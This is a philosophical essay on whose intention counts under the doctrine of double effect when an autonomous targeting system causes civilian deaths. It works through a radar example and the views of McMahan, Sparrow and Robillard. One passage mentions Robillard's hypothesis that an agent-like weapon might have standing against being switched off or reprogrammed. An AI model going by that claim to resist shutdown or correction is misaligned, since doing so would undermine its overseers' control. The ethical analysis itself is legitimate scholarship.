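# Whose Intention Counts Under Double Effect When an Autonomous System Causes Harm

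## Double effect and the people behind an autonomous system

Double effect is a doctrine in moral philosophy about acts that do both good and harm. Its defenders hold that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm, even a death, as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, although it would be wrong to aim at the same harm or use it as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* follows the usual account in tracing the idea to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who was writing about self-defence. Aquinas argued that someone who fends off an attacker may kill him, provided that the defender intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Catholic moralists later built a general principle on this argument. Doctors now appeal to it when they give strong painkillers to the dying, and writers on war use it to distinguish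 a raid on an arms factory from terrorism.

The doctrine pictures one person who forms a plan, knows roughly what it will do and carries it out. That picture fits badly once people use a delegated system, meaning a machine to which they have handed the choice of a particular act within limits they set. Engineers write the rule by which the machine chooses, somebody else decides what to use it for, a third person may press the button, and the machine picks the act. Since double effect turns on what the agent intends, anyone who applies it to such an act has to settle whose intention to look at. (Computer scientists have also approached the doctrine from the other side and formalised it so that a machine could apply it to its own options, as in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017).)

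### The four conditions

The traditional statement has four conditions, and an act must meet all of them. In the version that the theologian Joseph Mangan published in 1949, they come to this:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the agent produces the good one.
4. The agent has a reason for allowing the bad effect that is grave enough in proportion to it.

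The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Michael Walzer went further in his 1977 work on the ethics of war, arguing that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk or give up some of the benefit to reduce that harm. The doctrine has therefore never permitted all unintended harm. A doctor who treated kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not excuse herself by saying that she only meant to stop the pain.

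Conditions 2 and 3 overlap. Roughley (2007), in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, points out that condition 3 has two readings. If it concerns what the agent plans, it repeats part of condition 2, because using a harm as a means is one way of intending it. If it concerns only what causes what, regardless of the agent's plan, it has absurd results. Roughley imagines a pilot who bombs a munitions depot and accepts that children in a nearby school will die. The enemy surrenders, but only because of the children's deaths, which were not part of the pilot's plan. On the causal reading, the surrender makes the raid wrong, and the same raid would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing. It is sensible to treat the two conditions as a single intention condition: the agent must not intend the harm, either as an end or as a means.

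Catholic versions of double effect absolutely prohibit intended harm to the innocent. Many secular philosophers accept a weaker version, which McMahan (1994) describes in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* as a stronger presumption against intended harm to the innocent than against the same harm as a side effect. On this view, a large enough benefit could justify an intended killing, but it would have to be larger than if the same death were a side effect.

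### The two bombers

Philosophers usually explain the intention condition with a pair of pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians so that their government, fearing more slaughter, will surrender. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that some civilians will die. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan 2009) makes the two cases as alike as possible. Both pilots bomb the same military facility, both destroy the children's hospital next to it, and both win the war by doing so. The tactical bomber aims to destroy the facility. The terror bomber hits it only because the explosion will be big enough to destroy the hospital, and he counts on the children's deaths to frighten the enemy into surrendering.

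Victory is the end for both men. They differ in their means: for one it is the loss of the facility, for the other the deaths of the children. What remains is a side effect. (For the terror bomber, oddly enough, the wrecked facility is the side effect.)

Motive differs from intention. It covers the feelings and deeper reasons that move a person, and these do not determine what the person intends. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life may be sorry about the leg, but she still intends to remove it, because removing it is how she saves the patient. Similarly, the terror bomber may weep over the children and still intend their deaths. The tactical bomber may hate the enemy and be delighted by the casualty figures, even though his plan did not rely on any deaths.

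Jonathan Bennett, in a 1981 lecture in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, proposed separating the two pilots, without relying on what they feel, by asking each whether he would have been less likely to go if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on what else changes along with that belief. If nothing else changes, the terror bomber still thinks that enemy morale will collapse, so both pilots go. If every causal inference changes too, the tactical bomber reasons that his bombs must be going to miss, so both stay at home. The pilots' choices differ only if the change is limited to what the deaths would have caused. The terror bomber then expects no collapse of morale and stays at home, while the tactical bomber still expects to destroy his target and goes.

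Bennett thought this account of the difference in intention was true and reasonably clear. He also thought the difference was so slight that it was hard to believe it matters much morally. Defenders of double effect have to disagree with him about its moral importance, but they can use his test.

### Quinn's version

Bennett also raises a second difficulty, which could leave the intention condition ruling out almost nothing. The terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the government surrenders. If they all climbed out of deep shelters after the surrender, his plan would have worked just as well. By that reasoning, hardly anybody intends a death as a means, because the death itself is rarely needed to achieve the goal.

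Philippa Foot had seen the problem in an example that *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) quotes at length. Explorers are trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man who is stuck in its mouth. They blast him out with dynamite and explain that they never meant to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot thought that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse, since the death is so close to what the explorers aim at. Nobody had a good answer to how close is close enough, which philosophers call the problem of closeness.

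Warren Quinn tried to do without closeness. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves his purpose "precisely by way of their being so involved", and whether harm comes to them from that. Quinn called this direct agency, and it does not require the agent to intend the harm itself. Harmful agency is indirect when the agent intends no such involvement for the victims, or when what he intends for them does not contribute to their harm. The terror bomber intends his bombs to strike the civilians, and the bombs kill them, so his agency is direct even if he says he only needs them to look dead. The tactical bomber has no use for the civilians, so his agency is indirect. Quinn held that, other things being equal, direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency, because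 the agent also wrongs the victims by presuming that they are available for his purposes.

Fischer and colleagues offer a counterexample to Quinn's proposal. Jack wants to ask Mary out, so he tells Sam a made-up story to get him out of the library first. Sam drives off to a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills him on the way. Jack has violated a right of Sam's, if a minor one, and used him for his own purpose, and Sam has died as a result, so Quinn's definition seems to put Jack in the same category as the terror bomber. Quinn could reply that the harm must flow from the very feature that served the agent, which was Sam's absence, not his drive. But then the definition excludes the terror bomber too, because what served him was that the civilians seemed dead, and the problem of closeness returns. McMahan raises similar counterexamples, although he calls Quinn's the most promising reading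 of the doctrine and sets out to repair it. These objections are strongest where the harm results from a remote accident the agent did not foresee, and much weaker where the event that serves the agent's purpose is also the event that kills.

### Designer, deployer, operator

Both bombers choose their own targets, and either could say what the deaths were for. With a delegated system, several parties divide this work. The designer is whoever specifies, builds or trains the system, usually a team. Designers write down a specified objective, the goal or scoring rule that the system is to follow. The deployer, usually a commander in war, decides to use the system for some purpose. The operator starts the system, supervises it or approves what it proposes. One person can hold more than one of these roles, but the system itself selects the act.

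Much of the philosophical writing about these parties concerns blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The system has not malfunctioned. It selected the attack based on accurate information about the situation, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when an autonomous system does it.

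Sparrow first considers the programmers, whom it is fair to blame if they were careless. But if they told the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. More importantly for Sparrow, a system that learns from its surroundings will make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

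The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, since armies already hold officers responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable but rejects it for weapons that choose their own targets. The officer's orders influence such a machine without determining what it does, and the more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its actions.

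The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that to hold someone responsible is to treat them as a fit target for praise or punishment, and that punishment must be able to make its target suffer in a way we would take seriously. He thought no existing or planned weapon came close to meeting this condition. If one ever did, it would be a moral person, and sending it to die in place of a human soldier would only replace one person's death with another's.

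Sparrow also does not expect human approval of each strike to solve the problem for long, because combat speeds up, enemies jam communication links, and the side that lets its machines fire unsupervised gains an advantage. Even a pilot who makes the final decision to fire is already relying on a machine's decisions if an artificial intelligence has sorted and labelled her information. Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to control and too young to answer for what they do. He holds that a just war requires somebody who can justly answer for each death. He concludes that armies should not deploy such weapons, because that is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who would take the blame.

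Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, and philosophers now use it for alleged cases in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible. Not everyone accepts that such cases exist. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control of the car at the time, but he is responsible because he knowingly took the risk. A commander who knows that an autonomous weapon may kill civilians and sends it out anyway is in much the same position. On this view, there is a gap only if some other requirement for responsibility is not met, for instance if nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm. This is a serious reply to Sparrow, whose case against blaming the commander rests almost entirely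 on the commander's lack of control.

### Being responsible and intending

Even if the reply succeeds and the commander answers for everything the weapon does, that would not settle whether the strike met the intention condition. The driver with epilepsy is responsible for the cyclist's injuries but never intended them. The tactical bomber has to answer for the civilians he kills, though their deaths are a side effect. Someone can also intend harm without being responsible for it. A child soldier may shoot a villager deliberately and still be too young to punish fairly.

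Who is responsible afterwards is therefore a separate question from whose intention decides whether the act was permissible. T. M. Scanlon drew a related distinction in Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, between using moral principles to decide what to do and using them afterwards to appraise how somebody decided. He used it to attack double effect, arguing that its defenders often mistake a flaw in the agent's reasoning for the thing that makes the act wrong. Discussion of that criticism continues, for instance in Wołk's *Thomas M. Scanlon’s Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2025). But people who accept the doctrine need the distinction just as much. McMahan, who defends the relevance of intention, argues that a pilot can deliberate about his reasons before the raid and decide whether to fly it as a tactical bomber or as a terror bomber. For McMahan, the intention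 condition constrains a choice that somebody is about to make. With a delegated system, it is not obvious who is making that choice.

### The radar example

A worked case shows the difficulty. A commander orders her forces to silence an enemy radar for one day and uses a targeting system to find a way. She sets a limit of five expected civilian deaths. The designers have given the system a rule for ranking the plans that stay within the limit:

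score = p − 0.02d

p is the chance that the radar stays silent for the day, and d is the expected number of civilian deaths. Each expected death counts against a plan as much as a drop of two percentage points in its chance of success, so fifty expected deaths would cancel out certain success. The system finds two plans.

| Plan | What it hits | p | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The radar | 0.70 | 2 | 0.70 − 0.04 = 0.66 |
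| B | The radar, and the block where three civilian repair technicians sleep | 0.90 | 5 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |

Two bystanders near the radar die under either plan. The system picks Plan B, which also kills the three technicians. The plan's extra 0.20 comes only from their deaths, because nobody else can repair the radar that day.

A somewhat higher weight on civilian deaths would not have changed this. If w is the weight per death, Plan B scores higher whenever 0.90 − 5w is greater than 0.70 − 2w, or when w is below about 0.067. The designers could have tripled their weight to 0.06, and Plan B would still have scored higher, 0.60 to 0.58. At 0.07, Plan A scores higher. But at any weight, the rule subtracts the same amount for every death, whether or not the death helps the mission.

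Bennett's test shows which deaths help a plan succeed. If the two bystanders were away that night, Plan A would score 0.70 and Plan B 0.84, but neither plan's chance of success would change, so the bystanders' deaths are side effects. If the technicians survived the strike and got to work on the radar, Plan B's chance of success would fall to 0.70, its expected deaths to two and its score to 0.66. These are the same figures as Plan A's, so Plan B leads only because the technicians die.

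Under Quinn's version of double effect, it does not matter that the plan only requires the technicians to be unable to work for a day, just as the terror bomber only required civilians to seem dead. The strike serves its purpose through its effect on the technicians, and that effect is lethal. The deaths are also not bad luck of Jack's kind, because the same blast prevents the repairs and kills the technicians.

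So if a single officer had known all this and had chosen Plan B for its extra 0.20, she would be in the terror bomber's position. If five deaths are proportionate to a day without the radar, the proportionality condition rules out neither plan. The duty to minimise harm favours Plan A, but Plan A is a good deal less likely to work, and it is debatable how much chance of success a commander must give up to spare three lives. The intention condition is the part of the doctrine that counts most clearly against Plan B.

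No single officer knew all this, however. The designers know the rule but have never heard of this radar or the people who sleep beside it. The commander knows the site, including the block and who lives there, but she does not know the rule, so she cannot tell that Plan B ranks higher because it kills the people who would repair the radar. The operator who must approve the strike sees only "Plan B, within limits". McMahan distinguishes what is permissible given the agent's beliefs, given her evidence and given the facts, and for each of these people the three answers may well differ. Only the system's calculation combines the rule with the information about the technicians, and whether a calculation can amount to an intention is disputed.

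When Plan B goes ahead, should double effect examine the intention of the designers, the commander, the operator, the organisation they all serve, or the system? One fear is that no strike by a delegated system could meet the intention condition, and another is that every such strike would.

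## The view that each person answers for her own intention

The simplest answer is to apply double effect separately to each person in the chain, so that each answers only for her own intention. The designers, the commander and the operator each check their own plans, and nobody has to decide whether a machine can have purposes.

The case for this reading starts from the doctrine's purpose, which is to guide people who are about to act. A person can compare her plan with the four conditions, notice that it relies on somebody's death and change it. She cannot do that with another person's plan, which she may not know and has no power to revise. If other people's intentions counted against her, she could plan carefully and still do wrong for a reason she could not have discovered. In *Christian Moral Principles*, the Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez rejects the common assumption that involvement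 in something bad has a moral weight of its own, apart from what a person chooses. He therefore sees no need for a special principle about involvement in other people's wrongs. McMahan argues similarly in *Collectivist Defenses of the Moral Equality of Combatants* that no soldier can transfer so much autonomy to the state that he becomes free to kill innocent people intentionally, even if, as Noam Zohar holds, he also acts in war as an agent of a collective.

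Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it absurd that a pilot should decide whether he may drop his bombs by examining his own intention. McMahan replies that someone who wants to act permissibly usually decides whether an act is permissible before forming the intention to do it.

This reading also works when the thing that kills has no intentions. McMahan gives two examples in his 1994 article. In the first, you ask your wealthy uncle to run out and roll up your car windows as rain begins. You ignore the one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him as negligible, but it strikes and kills him. In the second, you want his fortune, so you send him out in the hope that lightning will kill him, and it does. The request, the risk and the death are the same in both versions, but McMahan thinks the difference in your intention entirely transforms the morality of what you do. By the same reasoning,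 a commander who chose a targeting system because she hoped it would find a way to kill the technicians would fail the intention condition, whatever went on inside the machine.

### The commander and the two pilots

The case is harder when the person who carries out the plan has a bad intention and the person who sends him does not. McMahan describes such a case in his 2009 paper. A commander in a just war has correctly worked out that destroying a military facility would contribute enough to victory to justify destroying the children's hospital next to it. He has two pilots. One would fly the mission for the right reason but is incompetent. Enemy air defences would probably shoot him down, and if they didn't, he would probably miss. The other is almost certain to get through and hit the target, but the commander knows that this pilot would drop the bomb only to destroy the hospital, hoping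 to win the war through terror.

McMahan believes that the competent pilot would act impermissibly and that the commander may send him anyway. He says that commanders are generally responsible only for their subordinates' behaviour, while subordinates are responsible for their own motives and intentions.

McMahan's main reason is that morality, as he understands it, demands that we not act with wrongful intentions but makes no similar demand that we stop other people from doing so. We have strong reasons to prevent harm, and preventing harm often means preventing wrongdoing. But if an act is wrong only because of the intention behind it, we have little reason to prevent it beyond any reason its effects give us. McMahan's example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife dead and has bought what he takes to be poison. It is in fact the only cure for her illness, and so rare and expensive that nobody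 could require him to give it up. McMahan thinks we should encourage Alfred to give it to her, although Alfred would be trying to murder her.

McMahan admits sending the terror bomber has drawbacks. The pilot will stain his moral record, and the commander has reason, for the pilot's sake, to want to prevent that. It may be worse for the people in the hospital to die wrongfully than to die as a side effect of a justified raid. And a killing done with a wrongful intention may be a worse event than the same killing done without one. McMahan thinks the importance of the mission outweighs all of this. Suppose you could either stop a murderer from pushing 100 people off a cliff or stop 101 other people from stumbling off one by accident, and the murderer would do no further harm either way. McMahan would save the 101. He would still prevent the accidents if they involved 100 deaths and one broken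 leg.

The cliff example is persuasive about how little bad intentions add to the badness of deaths, but it concerns people whom a bystander could save. The commander, by contrast, gives the pilot an aircraft, a bomb and a target. He also depends on the pilot's motive, since by McMahan's description the pilot would drop the bomb only to destroy the hospital. The commander's plan therefore relies on somebody who wants the children dead, even though it does not rely on their deaths. Catholic moral theologians have argued for centuries about when a person may rely on someone else's wrongdoing, and they draw finer distinctions than McMahan does.

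### Helping someone else do wrong

Thomas Aquinas reached a verdict much like McMahan's in the article *Whether it is lawful to borrow money under a condition of usury?*. He considered usury, or charging interest, a sin, and held that it is never lawful to induce someone to sin but is lawful to use another person's sin for a good end. So a borrower in need may go to a professional usurer who is ready to lend, because the borrower wants the loan, not the interest. McMahan's commander could likewise say that he wants the bombing, not the terror. But Aquinas adds that someone who entrusts money to a usurer who has no other means of practising usury gives a sinner the material for his sin and shares in the guilt. This is a problem for the commander if he supplies the aircraft, because the pilot could not bomb the hospital without one.

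Later theologians divided such help into formal and material cooperation. Flannery (2021), in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, traces these terms to a tradition that developed in the century before 1679, from which the eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori took them. Liguori calls cooperation formal, and always sinful, if the helper concurs in the wrongdoer's bad will. Cooperation is material if she concurs only in the bad action and does not intend the wrong. Material cooperation is permissible if the helper's own act is good or neutral in itself and she has a just reason for it, proportionate to the gravity of the wrong and to the closeness of her help. These conditions follow double effect, with the other person's wrongdoing in place of the side effect.

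A helper can share a wrongdoer's intention without sharing all of it. Grisez, in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*, imagines a gang boss who wants to burn down a rival's warehouse in revenge. Tony, who works for the rival, tells her when flammable goods will arrive. He cares nothing for revenge but loves watching fires. His cooperation is formal, because he and the boss both intend the burning.

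A helper can also intend something she dislikes. In another of Grisez's examples, a manager who loathes prostitution wants a contract to supply temporary staff, and the client expects some of the "hostesses" to provide sexual services. She arranges for an escort agency to supply them and only passes the bills along. Grisez counts this as formal cooperation because she intends the agency to do its part as her means of getting the contract. Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* (2012) argues that intending is different from wanting, since otherwise nobody could be coerced into formal cooperation.

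How closely someone helps matters only once it is clear that the helper does not share the wrongdoer's intention. The encyclopedia article *Sin, Cooperation in* calls an anaesthetist's help at a wrongful operation proximate, and that of a nurse who prepares the instruments remote. Fisher (1994), in *Co-operation In Evil*, stresses that even indispensable help can be unintentional. He suggests that more remote help is easier to justify partly because people who work closely with wrongdoers come to hope that the work succeeds. For Fisher, a company that makes morphine is only remotely involved in addiction, while a chemist who dispenses it to suspected addicts is much more closely involved.

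Grisez finds Liguori's two tests incomplete. He says the helper should also consider how many people the wrong will hurt, how sure she is of her own judgement, whether refusing would prevent the wrong, and what regular cooperation will do to her. Someone who regularly buys from growers who mistreat their workers, for example, may become less bothered by the mistreatment. Grisez sees no common scale for adding up these considerations, so the helper has to judge which set of reasons is stronger as a whole.

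It is unclear whether McMahan's commander cooperates intentionally in the pilot's wrongdoing. According to Fisher, a person cooperates intentionally either by sharing the wrongdoer's aim or by using the wrongdoing as a means to her own project. The commander does not share the pilot's aim. Whether he uses the wrongdoing depends on whether his means is the flight alone or the flight together with the pilot's motive for flying.

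Watt (2021), in *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?*, discusses a similar case, in which a spy tries to distract an enemy soldier by letting him find a lever that the soldier wrongly believes will release gas and kill civilians. Watt thinks it is at least morally relevant if only a wish to kill would make the soldier pull the lever, even if the spy does not intend him to have that wish. She is more lenient about mixed motives. If the lever really would divert gas away from a crowded district, it would arguably be permissible to ask the soldier to pull it for that reason, even though he might also have a homicidal motive. On this reasoning, McMahan's commander is easier to defend if the pilot would obey the order anyway and merely enjoys the thought of the hospital. But McMahan's pilot has no other motive, so the commander's position is more doubtful than McMahan allows.

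### Helping a machine

Liguori's definitions presuppose that the other party does wrong, since a formal cooperator shares that party's bad will and a material cooperator assists that party's bad act. Miller (2025) gives reasons to doubt that a weapon can have such a will or commit such an act. He grants that an autonomous weapon can select among options, control its own firing and correct itself from feedback, and so can be causally responsible for what happens. But he concludes that it cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot recognise innocence or duty or act for a moral reason. The theologian Charles Camosy agrees in Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*, an interview about a court brief that he and other Catholic scholars filed in a lawsuit between the AI company Anthropic and the United States government. He adds that people who make a technology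 remain morally connected to how others use it.

If Miller and Camosy are right, a person who approves a machine's plan is a principal, not a cooperator, and double effect applies to her directly. This makes approval harder to justify for people who know what the plan is for. Suppose an operator learns that a human planner chose Plan B because it kills the technicians, and she launches it only because she fears punishment. She could say that she is a material cooperator, like the anaesthetist, and then argue about whether her reason was grave enough. If a machine chose Plan B and she knows why it ranked first, there is no other wrongdoer for her to cooperate with, and hers may be the first human decision in favour of killing them.

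The old tests for helping a wrongdoer still work between the people involved. Designers who sell a targeting system to a commander they know is hunting civilians are helping a human wrongdoer, so it makes sense to ask how grave the wrong is and how close their help comes to it. Building the feature that finds the civilians is closer to the wrong than selling a general planning tool, much as dispensing morphine to an addict is closer to its misuse than making the drug.

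Watt's lever case is the closest example of formal cooperation with a party that means no harm. In the second version, the soldier has no wish to kill, but he likes pulling levers and does not care that, as he believes, people will die. Watt argues that a spy who intends him to pull the lever cooperates formally, because the soldier's choice is wrong given his belief and his lack of any reason that could justify the deaths. A delegated system also has no malice, but the soldier has a conscience that he is ignoring. The system in the radar example subtracts something for every death, and it ranks plans for a purpose that might justify some deaths as side effects. Watt's spy also knows what the soldier believes, whereas the commander does not know how the system ranks its plans.

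### The radar strike, person by person

In the radar example, the person-by-person view clears everyone. The designers intended to build a system that finds effective plans and counts deaths against a plan. They had never heard of the technicians, so they could not have planned to use them. The commander intends to silence the radar and will accept up to five deaths. She does not know that three of those deaths would contribute anything, so she would choose the same system with the same limit if she thought the deaths would achieve nothing. The operator intends to launch a plan that her screen shows is within limits. None of them cooperates formally with the others, because none has a wrongful intention for the others to share.

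This result has much in its favor. None of these people reasoned as the terror bomber does, and it would be unjust to describe them as if they had. They can also meet the intention condition and still be at fault on other grounds. The commander still has to show that the deaths were proportionate and that she took care to reduce them. Miller holds that authorities who knew, or should have known, that a weapon's results were unpredictable are morally responsible if it causes unjust harm, and that designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. A defender of the view can say that the three people may have been careless, even culpably careless, like the driver with epilepsy.

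The problem with this view appears when a human does the machine's job. Suppose the commander had given the task to a staff officer, with the same orders and the same limit. The officer sets out the two plans and sees that under Plan A the technicians might get the radar working again within the day. He recommends Plan B because it kills them. Even if he is sorry about their deaths, he fails the intention condition as clearly as the terror bomber does, while the commander and the operator, who know nothing of his reasoning, still pass. If the system takes his place, the orders, the figures, the strike and the deaths are the same, but nobody fails the condition.

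Some defenders will accept this. They hold that the special wrong in the terror bomber's act lies in how one person treats others, so it does not occur without such a person, just as lightning does not wrong the uncle. McMahan cites an argument by Victor Tadros that supports them. If the causal role of a death mattered apart from anyone's intention, it should be better for an asteroid to knock a runaway trolley away from five people and into one than for it to knock a large man into the trolley's path, where his body stops it. Tadros finds no significant difference. But the commander's case differs from the asteroid's because she used the system precisely to weigh the options for her, and the staff officer's reason for preferring Plan B is also the reason it has the higher score.

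Accepting the result also has the odd consequence that a commander who expected the officer and the machine to pick the same plan would have a reason to give the job to the machine, though the technicians would be no better off. This is because all three of the drawbacks McMahan identifies (the stain on the subordinate's record, the special wrong to the victims, and the greater badness of an intended killing) arise only if the subordinate has a wrongful intention.

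McMahan's verdict about the two pilots does not justify Plan B either. The commander may overlook the pilot's motive because the raid has an acceptable reason, and a decent, competent pilot could fly the same mission and kill the same children as a side effect. The strike on the block has no reason that a decent planner could accept, because hitting it helps the mission only through its effect on the people asleep inside. The objection to Plan B is therefore to the behaviour, for which McMahan holds commanders responsible, and not only to a subordinate's private motive.

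So the commander passes because of what she doesn't know. If she read the list of targets, she would find the block on it and would have to ask why. If she learned why and still preferred Plan B for its better chance of success, she would be relying on the technicians' deaths. She would then fail on the person-by-person view, and no theory of machine minds would be needed to show it. Defenders of the view can therefore add a duty to find out before approving.

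It is harder to say how much she must find out. According to *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), the law of war requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of using weapons, but does not require the weapons to have intentions. The commander could fully meet that standard by foreseeing all five deaths, and could even name the people, without knowing that Plan B beats Plan A only because three of them die. The same paper points out that AI systems can keep detailed records of the options they rejected. Such a record would help her more than a casualty forecast, because comparing Plan A with Plan B would let her see what the three extra deaths were for.

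## The view that the designers' intention counts

On the person-by-person view, the designers of the targeting system meet the intention condition because they had never heard of the technicians. But they wrote the formula that ranks Plan B above Plan A, and anyone with the same figures could work out the ranking by hand. One could argue that the designers made the choice in advance, so double effect should examine their intention.

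### Robillard's argument

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (Robillard 2017) argues that we should look to the people behind an autonomous weapon rather than to the machine. Robillard is answering Sparrow's claim that such weapons can kill without leaving anybody to blame. He thinks this claim depends on an incoherent picture of the weapon as "somehow making genuine decisions but not being morally responsible" for them. He makes the same charge against Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who object to these weapons on the grounds that a machine cannot act for the right reasons.

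He also set out the argument on an Oxford University blog, in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*. It goes roughly like this:

1. An autonomous weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or it isn't. An agent, for Robillard, can guide itself by moral and other reasons, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests.
2. If the weapon is an agent, it is responsible for what it does in proportion to its autonomy. It may then also be wrong to switch it off, reprogram it or make it fight our wars.
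3. If it is not an agent, it makes no decisions of its own. It is a human institution in physical form, and it makes no moral difference whether people run the institution's procedures as software or in an office full of workers.
4. In that case, the people who designed and adopted the weapon are responsible for a harm to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have done otherwise. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other equipment failure.

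Robillard doubts that any weapon is an agent, although he admits he could be wrong about machines that learn. He therefore concludes that the killers are people, not robots. In a New York Times essay, *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* (2018), he imagines an army whose soldiers carry out by hand the same procedure as a robot's software. He suggests that this army would be no less troubling than the robot, because in both cases people are following a plan that other people made.

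The inference that a weapon decides nothing because it cannot be responsible is doubtful. A sheepdog decides which way to turn a straying ewe, and the shepherd does not make that decision beforehand, yet nobody holds the dog morally responsible. Robillard could correctly answer that a dog has interests and a weapon has none, but that difference doesn't show that a programmer made the weapon's choice.

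Robillard's argument is also about responsibility rather than intention. He judges the people behind the weapon by what they knew or should have known. He even concedes that what a weapon does may not match the intentions of the individuals who built and deployed it, and he attributes this to the blind spots of any large collective effort. His argument may well explain who is to blame for the technicians' deaths, but it does not identify anyone who intended them.

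### Choosing a rule and choosing a victim

Designers choose a system's rules rather than its individual victims, but they could still intend harm to those victims, because people often intend harm to victims they know only by description. A terror bomber, for example, intends to kill the children in a hospital without knowing their names.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, makes this point with a programmer called Tam, who sets an autonomous weapon to find and kill enemy combatants. Leveringhaus says that Tam, not the machine, makes the decision to take life. The machine has some leeway, since it may attack one combatant and not another, and perhaps nobody will ever know why. But an artillery operator who fires a mortar at enemy positions doesn't know which soldiers will die either. If Tam programmed the weapon to kill civilians instead, Leveringhaus says, he would be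 morally no different from someone who bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender.

Tam's intention covers each death because the description he gave the machine is also the reason each victim dies. The radar example doesn't work like that. The technicians die because they can repair the radar, and there is nothing in the designers' formula about people who repair things. If the designers had added a bonus for killing repair crews, they would have intended these deaths as a means, even if they had never heard of this radar. What they actually wrote is that success counts for a plan and deaths count against it. (Mistaken identity is a separate matter: philosophers disagree about whether designers who know a system's error rate are deliberately targeting the civilians it will misidentify.)

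People who set a goal don't always intend the means that turn out to achieve it. A woman who asks an estate agent to get the best price for her house doesn't intend the lies he tells the buyers. But a gang boss who tells his men to get the money back, whatever it takes, probably does intend the beating that follows, because he knows what they do and is counting on it. So whether designers intend the means their system finds depends partly on what they expected it to find.

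In Leveringhaus's example, the programmer also enters the details of a particular mission, which makes him partly a deployer. The example is therefore less useful for cases where designers write a general rule and hand it to a commander they may never meet.

### "If X, then kill"

A burglar who carries a gun and plans to shoot the owner if the owner wakes up has what philosophers call a conditional intention. He has this intention even if the owner sleeps through the burglary and nobody gets hurt. American law sometimes treats such a plan as a full intention. In Holloway v. United States (1999), the Supreme Court held that someone who takes a car intending to kill or seriously harm the driver if necessary has the intent that the federal carjacking law requires.

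The designers of the targeting system might also have had a conditional intention to kill civilians if that raised the chance of success by enough. Suppose somebody at a design meeting asks what will happen when a plan works only because civilians die, and the team decides to let the formula handle it. The team has then decided to use deaths as a means whenever the formula selects such a plan, and it is no defence that nobody at the meeting had heard of the radar. If the question never came up, the designers did not intend civilian deaths, even conditionally. They may still have been careless, since the question is a fairly obvious one to ask about a system that plans air strikes.

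A booby trap is the natural comparison. A farmer who wires a shotgun to the door of an empty house intends to shoot whoever opens it, although he doesn't know who that will be and may be asleep when it happens. Robillard points out that land mines have always "selected" their own victims. Leveringhaus adds that soldiers have often held their fire even under orders, whereas a weapon without an operator will carry out its programming, so nobody can revise the decision to kill. The farmer has also given up the chance to change his mind. In the radar example the operator could still refuse, though what her screen shows would give her little reason to.

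The targeting system differs from a shotgun trap in the role of the harm. The trap works by injuring people and would be pointless otherwise, but the targeting system would still be useful if killing civilians never helped, because it could rank the plans that hit radars. The farmer can also say exactly what will set off the gun, while the designers can state their condition only as a comparison between scores and could not list the situations that would satisfy it. Finally, the farmer picks the door, but the designers leave that choice to the commander, which makes them more like the company that makes mines than the soldiers who lay them.

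Robillard's other example, the Israeli Harpy, is a missile that flies a search pattern until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Its designers chose the kind of target, so their intention covers every radar it destroys, and a technician standing next to one would die as a side effect. The difficulty arises in the radar example because the designers fixed the targeting system's goal and left the means open, so the system can find the block where the technicians sleep, which a Harpy would not search for.

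*Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* (Zárdai 2023) defines autonomous agents by the objectives they pursue rather than by their behaviour, which even their designers often cannot predict. If designers train a system instead of writing its rule by hand, it may behave in ways that nobody specified, and there may be no rule to ask them about.

### A price on deaths

In the radar example, the designers' formula assigns a penalty of 0.02 to each expected death. Does setting that penalty amount to intending the deaths, accepting them, or neither?

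Road planners similarly accept some deaths when they decide how much to spend to prevent one, since more money would have made the roads safer. Few people would say the planners intend those deaths, which do nothing to make the roads work better. The weight the designers assign to civilian deaths seems to reflect the same sort of acceptance. Someone who wanted civilians dead would not design a system that always counts their deaths against a plan and, when two plans are equally likely to succeed, picks the one that kills fewer of them.

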